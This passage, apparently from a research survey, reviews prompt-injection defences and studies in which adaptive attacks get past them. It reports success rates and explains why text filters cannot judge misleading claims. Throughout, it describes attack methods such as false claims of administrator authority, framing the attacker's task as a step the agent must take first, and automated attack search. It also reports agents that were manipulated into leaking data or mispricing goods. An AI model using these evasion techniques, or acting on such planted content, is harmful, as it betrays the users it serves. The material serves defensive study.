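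PromptArmor's performance depends on the model that does the checking. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1. When Kang and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, the success rate of template attacks fell only from 46.8% to 25.9%.

### Listing the instructions a model intends to follow

IntentGuard, the defence that Kang and colleagues propose, lets the main model read the injection and then checks what the model plans to do about it. It works with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The software begins that reasoning with a statement that the model will repeat every instruction it needs to follow, and the model continues with a list. When the model is about to finish reasoning, the software has it revise the list in case its plan has changed.

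To find where each listed instruction came from, the software next slides a window along the whole input and counts the words the instruction shares with each window. If the best match lies in retrieved text, the system can ask the user for confirmation, or mask the passage and run the model again. The system doesn't flag the professor's homework instructions as long as the model doesn't list them.

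On AgentDojo, IntentGuard reduced the success rate of template attacks on Qwen3-32B from 46.8% to 4.3%. When there was no attack, the model completed 77.3% of the tasks both with and without IntentGuard. Across two models and two benchmarks, the only loss of usefulness was a fall from 84% to 81% on Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks. Kang and colleagues observed no false alarms, which is encouraging, but zero false alarms in AgentDojo's 97 tasks is still compatible with a true rate of about 3% per task.

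This scheme treats any instruction from retrieved text as malicious, even one the user wants the agent to follow. A user who asks an agent to complete the to-do items in an email has to mark the email as trusted or confirm each alarm. The method also relies on the model to list its intentions faithfully. In a test with attacks revised to defeat the defence, the model carried out 10.9% of all the instructions without listing them first.

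### Between wording and meaning

The tools in this section are harder to classify than a rule that deletes white text on a white background, which is clearly syntactic. Li and Liu describe injection detection as involving both meaning and patterns, and their results support this. A detector that flags harmless uses of "ignore" has learned something close to a keyword rule. DataFilter, however, can keep a to-do item in one task and delete the same sentence in another, depending on what the user asked for, which no rule about characters and markup could do.

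But these tools use meaning only to find instructions, and their training treats all other text as acceptable. Jacob and colleagues label a text benign if it contains no injection, even if it is malicious in some other way, so a page with a false statistic would get the same label as an accurate one. DataFilter is trained to copy whatever remains after the injection is removed, so copying a false sentence exactly counts as a success.

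In Schlichtkrull's example of a dishonest airline seller, the refund offer contains nothing for a detector to flag. It is also directly relevant to a user who wants a cheap ticket, so DataFilter would probably keep it. IntentGuard would find that the model is going to follow one instruction, to buy the cheapest ticket, and would correctly trace it to the user. The agent would still buy the wrong ticket. A detector that checks for a change of task would probably miss this too, because the agent stays on the task it was given.

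The attack collections behind the results above consist almost entirely of instructions, so the catch rates don't carry over to pages like this one. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) is a partial exception. It includes "context manipulation", a subtle framing that changes how a model understands its role without openly overriding its instructions. The paper's filter measures how closely a passage resembles known attacks and how far it is from ordinary retrieved text. It reduced the success rate of these attacks from 68.4% to 38.6% on a group of models that are now several years old. It also wrongly flagged 8.2% of harmless passages, and most of the defence's false alarms came from instruction-like material such as technical documentation. Even context manipulation concerns the model's role, not whether a price or a medical claim is true.

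OpenAI reports that detectors placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch the most developed attacks that combine a false claim with an instruction, such as an office email about a restructuring, even though the instruction should give them something to find. Asking an assistant to forward a file is normal in an office. The request becomes an attack because the sender is lying about who authorised it, and the detector often has no information that would reveal the lie. In another OpenAI example, a user asks an agent only to answer the overnight mail, and misinformation in one email leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker.

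## How these defences fare against attackers who adapt

DataFilter's attack success rate of 1.2% on AgentDojo was measured with static attacks. Other researchers wrote the attack texts before DataFilter existed, and everyone who uses the benchmark reuses the same wording. Someone attacking a real system can notice that a text has failed, change it and try again. Researchers simulate this with adaptive attacks, which they revise in response to the particular defence.

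Repetition alone helps the attacker. If each new wording has an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A benchmark that tries one wording per scenario would report the 2%. In practice the attacker's odds are even better, because failed attempts offer some idea of what to change.

Static attacks also go out of date. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a standard AgentDojo attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. Any filter tested on that model with that attack would therefore have scored perfectly. An adaptive attack on the same unprotected model succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

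### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. They attacked these with gradient methods (which use a model's internal calculations), reinforcement learning, automated search and people. For the human attacks, they ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

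Two of the simplest defences only rearrange the model's input. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text. Attack success rates were as low as 1% for fixed attacks but rose above 95% against both defences when attackers used an adaptive search.

The 1% starting point overstates how much Spotlighting protects on its own, because it was measured with Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model its developers had already trained to resist injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting gave little protection even against the fixed attack, which succeeded 28% of the time with it and 30% without it.

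The table gives more results from AgentDojo. An adaptive attack counts as successful if any of up to 800 attempts worked. The fixed attack scored 0% against GPT-5 Mini in every row.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
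| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard did best among the detectors on Gemini, at 71%, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues consider it unclear whether any of this protection would remain after tuning the detector to an acceptable false positive rate.

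Nasr and colleagues say the detectors failed because many successful texts are not obviously harmful and show no clear intention to override the user's request. A detector that sees such a passage out of context cannot flag it without also flagging many of the harmless notes and notices it resembles. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem, though Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

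The automated attacker had an advantage because it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which outsiders seldom get from a commercial product. But the contest participants had less feedback and still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors.

MELON, the last defence in the table, runs the model a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If the model tries to use the same tools in both runs, the retrieved text is probably responsible. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, an attacker that knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios, and one that knew the design succeeded in 95%. Keeping a defence secret may therefore help a little. Security researchers don't usually rely on secrecy, following the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

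Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. This fits the results for Gemini better than those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the adaptive success rate from 75% to 47%. But the automated search varies considerably from run to run, and the researchers expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

Human participants did better than the automated search in the 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares many people with a single run of a program, and the best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%. Most submissions failed, and some defences made attacks noticeably harder. MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, which is a real obstacle for an attacker with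 a few tries but a much smaller one for an attacker with thousands.

### What counts as adaptive

Adaptive tests vary widely in how much the attacker knows and how hard it tries. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, gave the attacker full access to the internals of both the model and the defence. They tested eight defences on 100 cases, and their attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. Protect AI's detector caught 61% of the original attacks, but 1% of the adapted attacks on one model and 10% of those on the other.

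The two models, Vicuna-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, were small and are now old. The attacks also relied on adding machine-generated strings, many of them gibberish, that exploit quirks in how a particular model processes text. Few outsiders could do this to a commercial model whose internals are secret. The study is good evidence that detectors are fragile, but it has little bearing on persuasion, since nobody would find the strings convincing.

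Wang and colleagues tested DataFilter against two adaptive attackers. They first wrote attacks themselves, some of them addressed directly to the filter, and these succeeded at most 1% of the time. That result alone would have supported a claim that DataFilter resists adaptive attacks. The 83% success rate already mentioned came from the second attacker, the automated search from the study by Nasr and colleagues. DataFilter still did better than its competitors, as the same search reached 93% against PromptArmor and between 94% and 99% against the others. With DataFilter in place, the agent could also still complete 76% of ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker with this much knowledge of the system unrealistic but useful as a worst case.

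*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compares the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the success rate averaged across the defences was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for the adaptive attacks.

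Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on 40 that the researchers picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. This choice is a less likely explanation for PIGuard's result, because the same 40 cases were also run with no defence. Adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 33.8% of the time on average with PIGuard and 32.1% without it. Against static attacks, PIGuard had cut the average success rate from 33.3% to 3.3%.

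### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train the main model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. This avoids a separate filter, but early attempts fared no better. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. StruQ, an earlier method that trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case they tried. They compare this with image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks had also failed to protect against new ones. Training there gave meaningful robustness only when developers generated new attacks against the model as it learned.

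Training a model on new attacks is not enough if those attacks are too similar. He et al. used an automated attacker to generate new training examples for Qwen3-4B, and it converged on two templates that worked. The trained model resisted those templates, but the success rate of one unseen style of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Their own method, RETA, rewards the attacker for variety. It also trains the model to reason, before each action, about whether it follows from what the user asked. The average success rate of adaptive attacks fell to 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, with little loss on ordinary tasks. No single attack exceeded 7.5%, or three cases out of 40. These are the best results in the comparison, but so far only RETA's developers have attacked it. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked equally good at that stage. In some of the remaining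 failures, the model identified the planted request as untrustworthy but still carried it out.

### Frontier models in 2026

The largest public test of leading models is a contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

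Only 0.5% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

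The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The share that worked was 2.5% on Opus 4.5, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL. Attacks that had worked on Opus also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen worked on Opus. Attacks collected against weak models are therefore a poor test of a strong one.

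OpenAI has since used automated attackers in training on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that learned by playing against a varied group of defending models, which were learning at the same time. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent main models. In scenarios from the Gray Swan contest, GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in far more cases than the human participants had.

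OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. The new model resisted every attack from the contest's human participants, apart from one scoring error. GPT-Red's own attacks on the new model in the contest's scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. Both results probably overstate the model's security, because the human attacks were not adapted to the new model and GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, though not in those scenarios. On other attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", though the tests left out the additional safeguards in OpenAI's products.

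Google DeepMind reached the same view in November 2026. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) reported that the fixed attacks in static benchmarks no longer worked on frontier models. The contest attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time when researchers reran them on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know whether this meant that developers had solved the problem.

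In 100 test scenarios, the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the user was booking a tutor. Harmless goals are a better test of whether a model has learned to ignore instructions in retrieved text, because a model that refuses to leak a password may only have recognised the danger. A team of AI agents wrote the attacks and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

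Kurakin and colleagues report the share of scenarios in which the model resisted. The table shows the share in which it failed, calculated from their figures. The attacker had up to 150 attempts in every column except the last.

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
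|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

The row for Gemini 4 Argon shows how much a result depends on the attacker. A developer who tested the model only against the three Flash attackers would have seen no failures in 100 scenarios, but a stronger attacker broke 13 of them, and 34 with more attempts. The three open-weight models at the bottom failed against almost any attacker, despite high scores on tests of general ability.

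For these figures, the researchers switched off the separate defences that Google normally places around Gemini. In another test they left those defences on and used AgentDojo's scenarios, where most of the attacker's goals are openly malicious. Gemini 3.6 Flash then failed in only 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 99 of 100 in the table. But the attacker was also weaker and had only 25 attempts, so it's unclear how much of the difference was due to the defences. The researchers attacked no Claude or GPT models, so the table can't be used to compare the leading developers.

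### Requests that look like part of the job

Nasr and colleagues found that successful texts often present the attacker's task as something the agent must do before it can finish the user's. Wang and colleagues saw the same technique in DataFilter's failures. Kurakin and colleagues attribute Gemini 4 Argon's strength as an attacker partly to its skill at making the unwanted action look necessary for the user's task, and partly to wording that arouses less suspicion.

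In an example from outside a benchmark, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, talking to customers, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then sent the real agent a message with false details that identified the sender as a trusted administrator. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

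The agent failed because it accepted a false claim of authority, like the one in the office email about a restructuring. Many of the texts that got past detectors also rely on a claim about a company policy, a technical fault or a required procedure.

But all these attacks still request a particular action, and the experiments score them by whether the model takes it. The results therefore show that filters fail when persuasion accompanies an instruction, but not how often a model would accept a page that relies only on argument, misreporting or omission. Kurakin and colleagues' scoring would count an agent as having resisted the attack if it believed a false statement in the planted text and repeated it to the user but didn't take the requested action.

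## Why wording alone cannot show that a claim is misleading

A filter works on text, but whether a claim is true usually depends on something outside the text. Schlichtkrull's two airline-ticket sellers illustrate the problem. Both charge £100, but one page contains a command to ignore competitors and the other a promise to refund 90% of the price. Given how the filters described so far work, they would probably treat the two pages like this:

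| Filter | Page with the command | Page with the refund promise |
|---|---|---|
| Link and image rules | Pass it, because the offer needs no link | Pass it for the same reason |
| Phrase list | Deletes the command if the list covers its wording | Passes it |
| Hidden-text rule | Deletes the command only if visitors can't see it | Passes it, because the offer is in plain view |
| Instruction detector | Flags the page | Finds no instruction |
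| Sanitiser | Deletes the command and keeps the price | Copies the whole offer |
| Check on which instructions the model plans to follow | Traces the command to the page | Traces the purchase to the user's own request |

A filter can find the command in the first page, but nothing in the second page shows whether that page is harmless. If the seller pays the refunds, the ticket costs £10 after the refund and the agent should probably buy it. If the seller keeps the money, the agent has paid £100 and may have passed over a cheaper ticket.

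Suppose an honest seller and a fraudulent one publish identical pages. A filter whose only input is the page has to treat both sellers alike, so it either blocks an honest offer or lets a fraud through. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a filter that blocks this page 30% of the time blocks the honest seller 30% of the time and misses the fraud the other 70%.

A large model used as a filter might flag the offer as too good to be true, because airlines almost never refund 90% of a fare. That is a sensible guess, but it relies on knowledge of how airlines generally behave, not of this particular seller. That knowledge would be much less useful if the promised refund were 10%.

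### The best that any text filter can do

Honest and misleading pages are seldom identical, so a filter may still do better than chance. How much better depends on how far the two groups of texts differ. Let *H* be the distribution of honest pages and *M* the distribution of misleading ones, so that *H*(*A*) is the probability that an honest page belongs to some set of texts *A*. If a filter flags the texts in *A*, its false positive rate is *H*(*A*). Its false negative rate, the share of misleading pages that it lets through, is 1 − *M*(*A*). The two add up to

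1 − (*M*(*A*) − *H*(*A*)).

The total variation distance, TV(*H*, *M*), is the largest value this difference can take for any set of texts. Therefore

lowest possible sum of the two error rates = 1 − TV(*H*, *M*).

The distance is 0 if every text is equally likely in both groups, and 1 if the groups share no texts. The best filter flags each text that is more probable among misleading pages than among honest ones. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting classifiers' mistakes, proves the equivalent result that the lowest sum equals the overlap of the two distributions.

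Suppose a phrase appears in 70% of misleading pages and 20% of honest ones, and a filter checks only for that phrase. It wrongly flags 20% of the honest pages and misses 30% of the misleading ones, so its error rates add up to 50%. If the people who write misleading pages then cut their use of the phrase to 20%, the filter misses 80% of their pages and still flags 20% of the honest ones, which brings the sum to 100%. Flagging one page in five at random would work equally well. Designers of covert radio signals aim for the same result. In *A Finite Block Length Achievability Bound for Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2018), the sender tries to push the sum of the two error rates close to 100%, where an eavesdropper's best test is hardly better than one that ignores the signal.

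Language models can easily change a text's surface features. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) found that models could rewrite true and false news items to include chosen superficial cues, such as particular words, without changing whether the content was true.

Attackers can't copy honest pages completely, because their page has to contain the claim that benefits them. If hardly any honest page makes that claim, a filter can look for the claim itself. One of Schlichtkrull's examples offers free flights for life in return for 50 bitcoin, and a filter could look for that offer because few honest airlines make it. Wording is least helpful for judging claims that honest people make all the time, such as those about discounts, refund policies or good trial results.

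*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies the same reasoning to programs that try to tell machine-written text from human writing. It measures a detector by the probability that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing. That probability cannot exceed

½ + TV − TV²/2.

A distance of 0.5, as in the phrase example, allows at most 0.875. The paper also estimated the distance for several language models and found that it shrank as the models improved. A similar estimate for misleading web pages would require a large collection of pages already checked against the facts.

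A low sum does not guarantee a good filter, because the formula counts both errors equally. Where misleading pages are rare, false alarms matter more. *Beyond Belief* (2026) gives an example with models that decide whether to act on genuine and false messages. In single runs, a warning about misinformation reduced harmful actions by Llama 3.1 8B from 77.5% to 56.4%, but correct actions on genuine requests also fell, from 97.5% to 91.1%. Combining the warning with special training reduced harmful actions to 12.9% and 7.4% on the two models tested, and the error rates added up to only about 37% and 36%. But the models failed on roughly a quarter of genuine requests, and *Beyond Belief* advises against the combination.

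### Misleading with true sentences

A page can mislead without containing a false sentence. A food-supplement page that describes one favourable trial and omits two unfavourable ones may be accurate in every line. If the favourable trial were the only one, the same text would be a fair account of the evidence. A filter that reads only the page cannot distinguish these cases, even if it checks every sentence perfectly. To find the omission, someone would have to search for other trials.

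A filter can't just flag pages that leave things out, because every page does. Whether an omission misleads also depends on what the reader wants to know. The supplement page may fully answer a user who asks how that trial was run but badly mislead one who asks whether the supplement works. A sanitiser that receives the user's request could in principle distinguish these two cases, but it still couldn't detect from the page that the other trials exist.

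### Style and truth

False text might still be detectable by its wording if people write differently when they lie. Earlier studies found that certain words and stylistic habits were more common in deceptive human writing. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether such clues remain when a language model writes the text.

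The researchers used Grover, a model that could both write and classify news. In one test, Grover answered questions about CNN articles, and the researchers sorted its answers into true and false. In another, they reversed the meaning of a few statements in *New York Times* articles by adding or removing words such as "not". They kept the changes small because people who lie tend to stay close to the truth. For comparison, they also tested whether the detector could distinguish human from machine writing. For the results below, they first trained the detector on examples of the same kind.

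| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human or machine writing | 83–95% |
| True or false machine-written answers | 71% |
| True or false answers of at most 10 words | 62% |
| Original articles or articles with 10 changes | 65% |
| Original articles or articles with 2 changes | 53% |

The detector could often recognise a single machine-written sentence in a long article, but it was much worse at judging whether the sentence was true. Part of its 71% score may come from length, because an answer counted as false if any statement in it was false, which made false answers longer on average. A simple program that looked only at length scored 56%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a more extreme case of learning the wrong thing, in which a detector flagged nearly every document of an unfamiliar kind, whether or not the document contained an injection.

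Recognising machine writing does little to help find falsehoods when honest people also use language models. Schuster and colleagues point out that a truthful author and a liar who use the same model may produce text in the same style.

Two volunteers also judged about 100 of the true and false answers. The researchers scored their judgements with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed falsehoods and false alarms. The volunteer who had only the text scored 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71, while the one who could consult outside sources scored 0.84. The comparison is rough because there was only one person in each condition, but it suggests that access to evidence helped more than close reading.

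Grover is very old for a language model. A current model would probably detect more of the reversed statements because it has stored more facts about the events in the articles. Comparing text with stored facts is a different skill from recognising a dishonest style, and it doesn't help with claims about a private company's refunds or anything that happened after training.

People aren't good at recognising lies either. Schlichtkrull writes that human experts perform "at or below chance", citing Bond and DePaulo (2006). *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, the paper cited, reports slightly better results. Across 206 documents and 24,483 judges, people classified 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so the error rates in the formula add up to about 92%.

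Most of these judges watched or heard a stranger, which is not much like reading a web page, but those who read transcripts did not differ significantly in accuracy from those who heard the speaker. Bond and DePaulo also warn against dismissing the ability to detect lies, since the effect is larger than about 60% of those in a survey of social psychology. But the ability is still weak, and a filter that missed half of all lies and flagged four in ten truths would be useless.

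In March 2026, OpenAI argued that for an input classifier, catching attacks like the office email about a restructuring becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation". OpenAI gave no detection rates to support this claim, but the claim fits the evidence on lie detection.

### Instruction detectors tested on persuasion

Researchers have only recently begun to test instruction detectors on text that persuades without giving instructions. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors on invented reviews of travel services such as taxi drivers and surf schools. The reviews falsely reported safety problems at competing businesses and contained no instructions to the models. Without a filter, the reviews influenced the models' recommendations nearly as often as injected instructions did.

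The table shows how often each detector flagged a text. The last two columns give the false negative and false positive rates, calculated from the researchers' figures.

| Detector | Instructions flagged | False reviews flagged | Genuine reviews flagged | Sum of error rates for instructions | Sum of error rates for false reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 46% | 0% | 0% | 54% | 100% |
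| Lakera Guard | 84% | 22% | 8% | 24% | 86% |

Protect AI's detector did no better on the false reviews than a program that never flags anything, and Lakera Guard did a little better. Both did much better on instructions, which their developers built them to find. The researchers had not adjusted the reviews to get past either detector. The reviews were not addressed to an AI, but at least one contained a grammatical command, because it ended by urging travellers to choose a particular business.

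*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure with an agent that searches several times and then writes a report. The planted pages promoted an invented measure of product quality on which one product did very well. A language model checked each page for text that tried to command an AI, but this did not stop the manipulation. The page that introduced the measure agreed with mainstream opinion about which products were best and never mentioned the one the attacker wanted to promote. Even a careful reader would have had little reason to object to that page by itself.

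*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found a comparable gap on AgentDojo between attacks that plant instructions and attacks that plant data. Injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, even with no added defence. Data attacks succeeded between 22.2% and 50.0% of the time against every defence except one, which tracks how data moves through the agent.

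A developer can instead use a filter that looks for misleading content. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to look for bias in what an agent was about to store in its long-term memory after reading social media comments. GPT-4.1 caught 82.1% of 7,000 records based on comments written to bias the agent, and wrongly flagged 5.6% of 1,000 neutral comments. This is far better than the instruction detectors did on false reviews. But the detection rate was 98.4% for comments about public figures, 69.3% for advertisements, and 63.0% for politics.

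The test is easier than real use because its honest comments are neutral. A filter that flagged every strong opinion would do well on it, but in real use would also remove sincere praise and justified complaints. Testing whether the filter can recognise manipulation would require honest comments that are as opinionated as the planted ones.

Classifiers that check requests for harmful content have a related weakness. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested several on requests for articles based on false claims. Newer classifiers flagged more of these requests than older ones but still missed many. One request was for an article about full-time jobs falling throughout the Biden administration. It is worded like an ordinary economics request, and only employment statistics show that the premise is false. The test covered users' requests rather than retrieved text, but a web page could make the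 same claim.

### What the impossibility proofs cover

Two papers prove that certain kinds of filtering are impossible. Both mainly address stopping harmful requests and answers, so how far the proofs apply to misleading pages depends on the proofs' assumptions.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) mainly study semantic rules, such as a ban on explaining how to commit a crime. Their first result uses Rice's theorem. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, then by this theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. No filter can therefore reliably recognise every malicious program that a model might read or write. They note that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, although detecting viruses is difficult in practice too.

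Their second result applies to answers of limited length. It assumes that a model can encode its answer in any way the user asks, and that the user may have a decoding method the filter lacks. Any innocent-looking answer could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so a filter that must block forbidden content in every form has to permit either everything or nothing. Real models make mistakes when they encode text, but Glukhov and colleagues expect models with programming tools to come close to meeting the encoding assumption.

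Neither proof carries over directly to persuasion. A page that praises a supplement isn't a program, and its author has no reason to encode the claim, because the model has to understand it to believe it. The filters in these proofs fail because they can't extract information that is in the text, whereas the information needed to judge the refund promise isn't on the page. This makes persuasion harder to filter in one respect, because no amount of computing on the page will show whether the promise is misleading. Outside evidence may show it, which is the reason to fact-check.

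In a third argument, Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user can ask for harmless pieces of a program in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. Each piece passes the filter because only the combination is harmful. Similarly, a selective account made of true sentences passes a sentence-by-sentence check because only the account as a whole is misleading.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that run faster than the model they protect. They rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. One such puzzle asks for

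*r* raised to the power 2*ᵗ*, modulo *n*,

where *n* is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square the number *t* times in sequence.

Ball and colleagues prove that, if such puzzles exist, someone can hide a harmful request in the random choices used to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and recover the request, but a filter that runs for much less time can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof shows that at least one such model exists. Ball and colleagues call the model they construct contrived, since it is built to search for hidden puzzles and follow the requests it recovers. A filter with as much time as the model could also find the hidden request, but extra time would not help it judge the refund promise.

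Ball and colleagues' result on filtering answers is closer to the problem of persuasion. It holds even for filters more powerful than the model, within the usual limits of cryptography. An outside "oracle" determines what counts as harmful, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. Ball and colleagues suggest viewing the oracle as nature or the environment, and note that in some situations the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out. Similarly, a buyer learns whether the refund is real by waiting three days. However, the oracle in the proof is artificial, because it finds harm by solving puzzles hidden in the answer.

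Glukhov and colleagues favour ordinary security measures such as access controls and user monitoring, while Ball and colleagues conclude that judgement has to be part of the model and can't be left to external filters. Built-in judgement would not be enough to catch misleading claims, since even a model with excellent judgement can't tell from the page alone whether a seller pays refunds.

### Why spam filters work

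Email providers filter spam and phishing fairly well, but this doesn't show that wording is enough, because their filters also use other information. They can check which server sent a message, whether the domain's owner authorised that server, how many other people received the same text and how often recipients reported it. The formula still applies when these facts are added to the text, and adding them can increase the distance between honest and deceptive messages but never reduce it.

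Spam is also easier to filter because its definition does not depend on truth. An unwanted advertisement sent to a million people is spam even if its claims are true.

Zendel and colleagues describe a similar change at review sites, which found that the text of a review was not enough to identify fakes and began to use coordination between accounts, the timing of reviews and the network of who reviews what. They cite an earlier study of Yelp in which reviewers' behaviour predicted which reviews the site had filtered out much better than their language did.

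A sender's history helps partly because it supplies more text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) addresses the pessimistic bound on detecting machine writing by considering several texts from one source. If the two kinds of source differ even slightly, the distance between them approaches 1 exponentially as the number of texts grows. In the phrase example, suppose a filter reads 10 independent pages from each source and flags the source if at least 5 contain the phrase. It wrongly flags about 3% of honest sources and misses about 5% of misleading ones, compared with 20% and 30% for single pages. But if both kinds of source use the phrase equally often, reading more pages does not help.

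Filters for retrieved text could use the signals that Schuster and colleagues list: a page's address, how its content spreads, which users share it and how often people report it. They warn that this information is noisy and often incomplete, especially before many people have seen the content.

An AI agent may not receive the available information about a text's origin. Iqbal (2026) explains in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that a browser uses the type and source of a page element to determine what the element may do, whereas agents usually receive the page as plain text or a screenshot. A stranger's review then looks much like a statement by the site's owner. Browsers also misidentify sources. On 1,270 real pages, Iqbal's system attributed 2.3 times as many elements to third parties as the browser did, and the browser wrongly attributed 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself.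 A reputation score for the whole site would therefore cover a lot of text that the site's owner did not write. A seller who opened a website last week also has almost no history for a filter to use, whether or not the refunds are real.

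## How much retrieved evidence changes a model's answer

Once a misleading page passes the filters, its effect depends on how much weight the model gives it. The model may have learned a different answer in training, and other retrieved pages may disagree with the misleading one. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) describes a knowledge conflict as a factual question asked after a text that contradicts what the model learned, such as a statement that the capital of France is London. Researchers also use the term for contradictions between retrieved pages.

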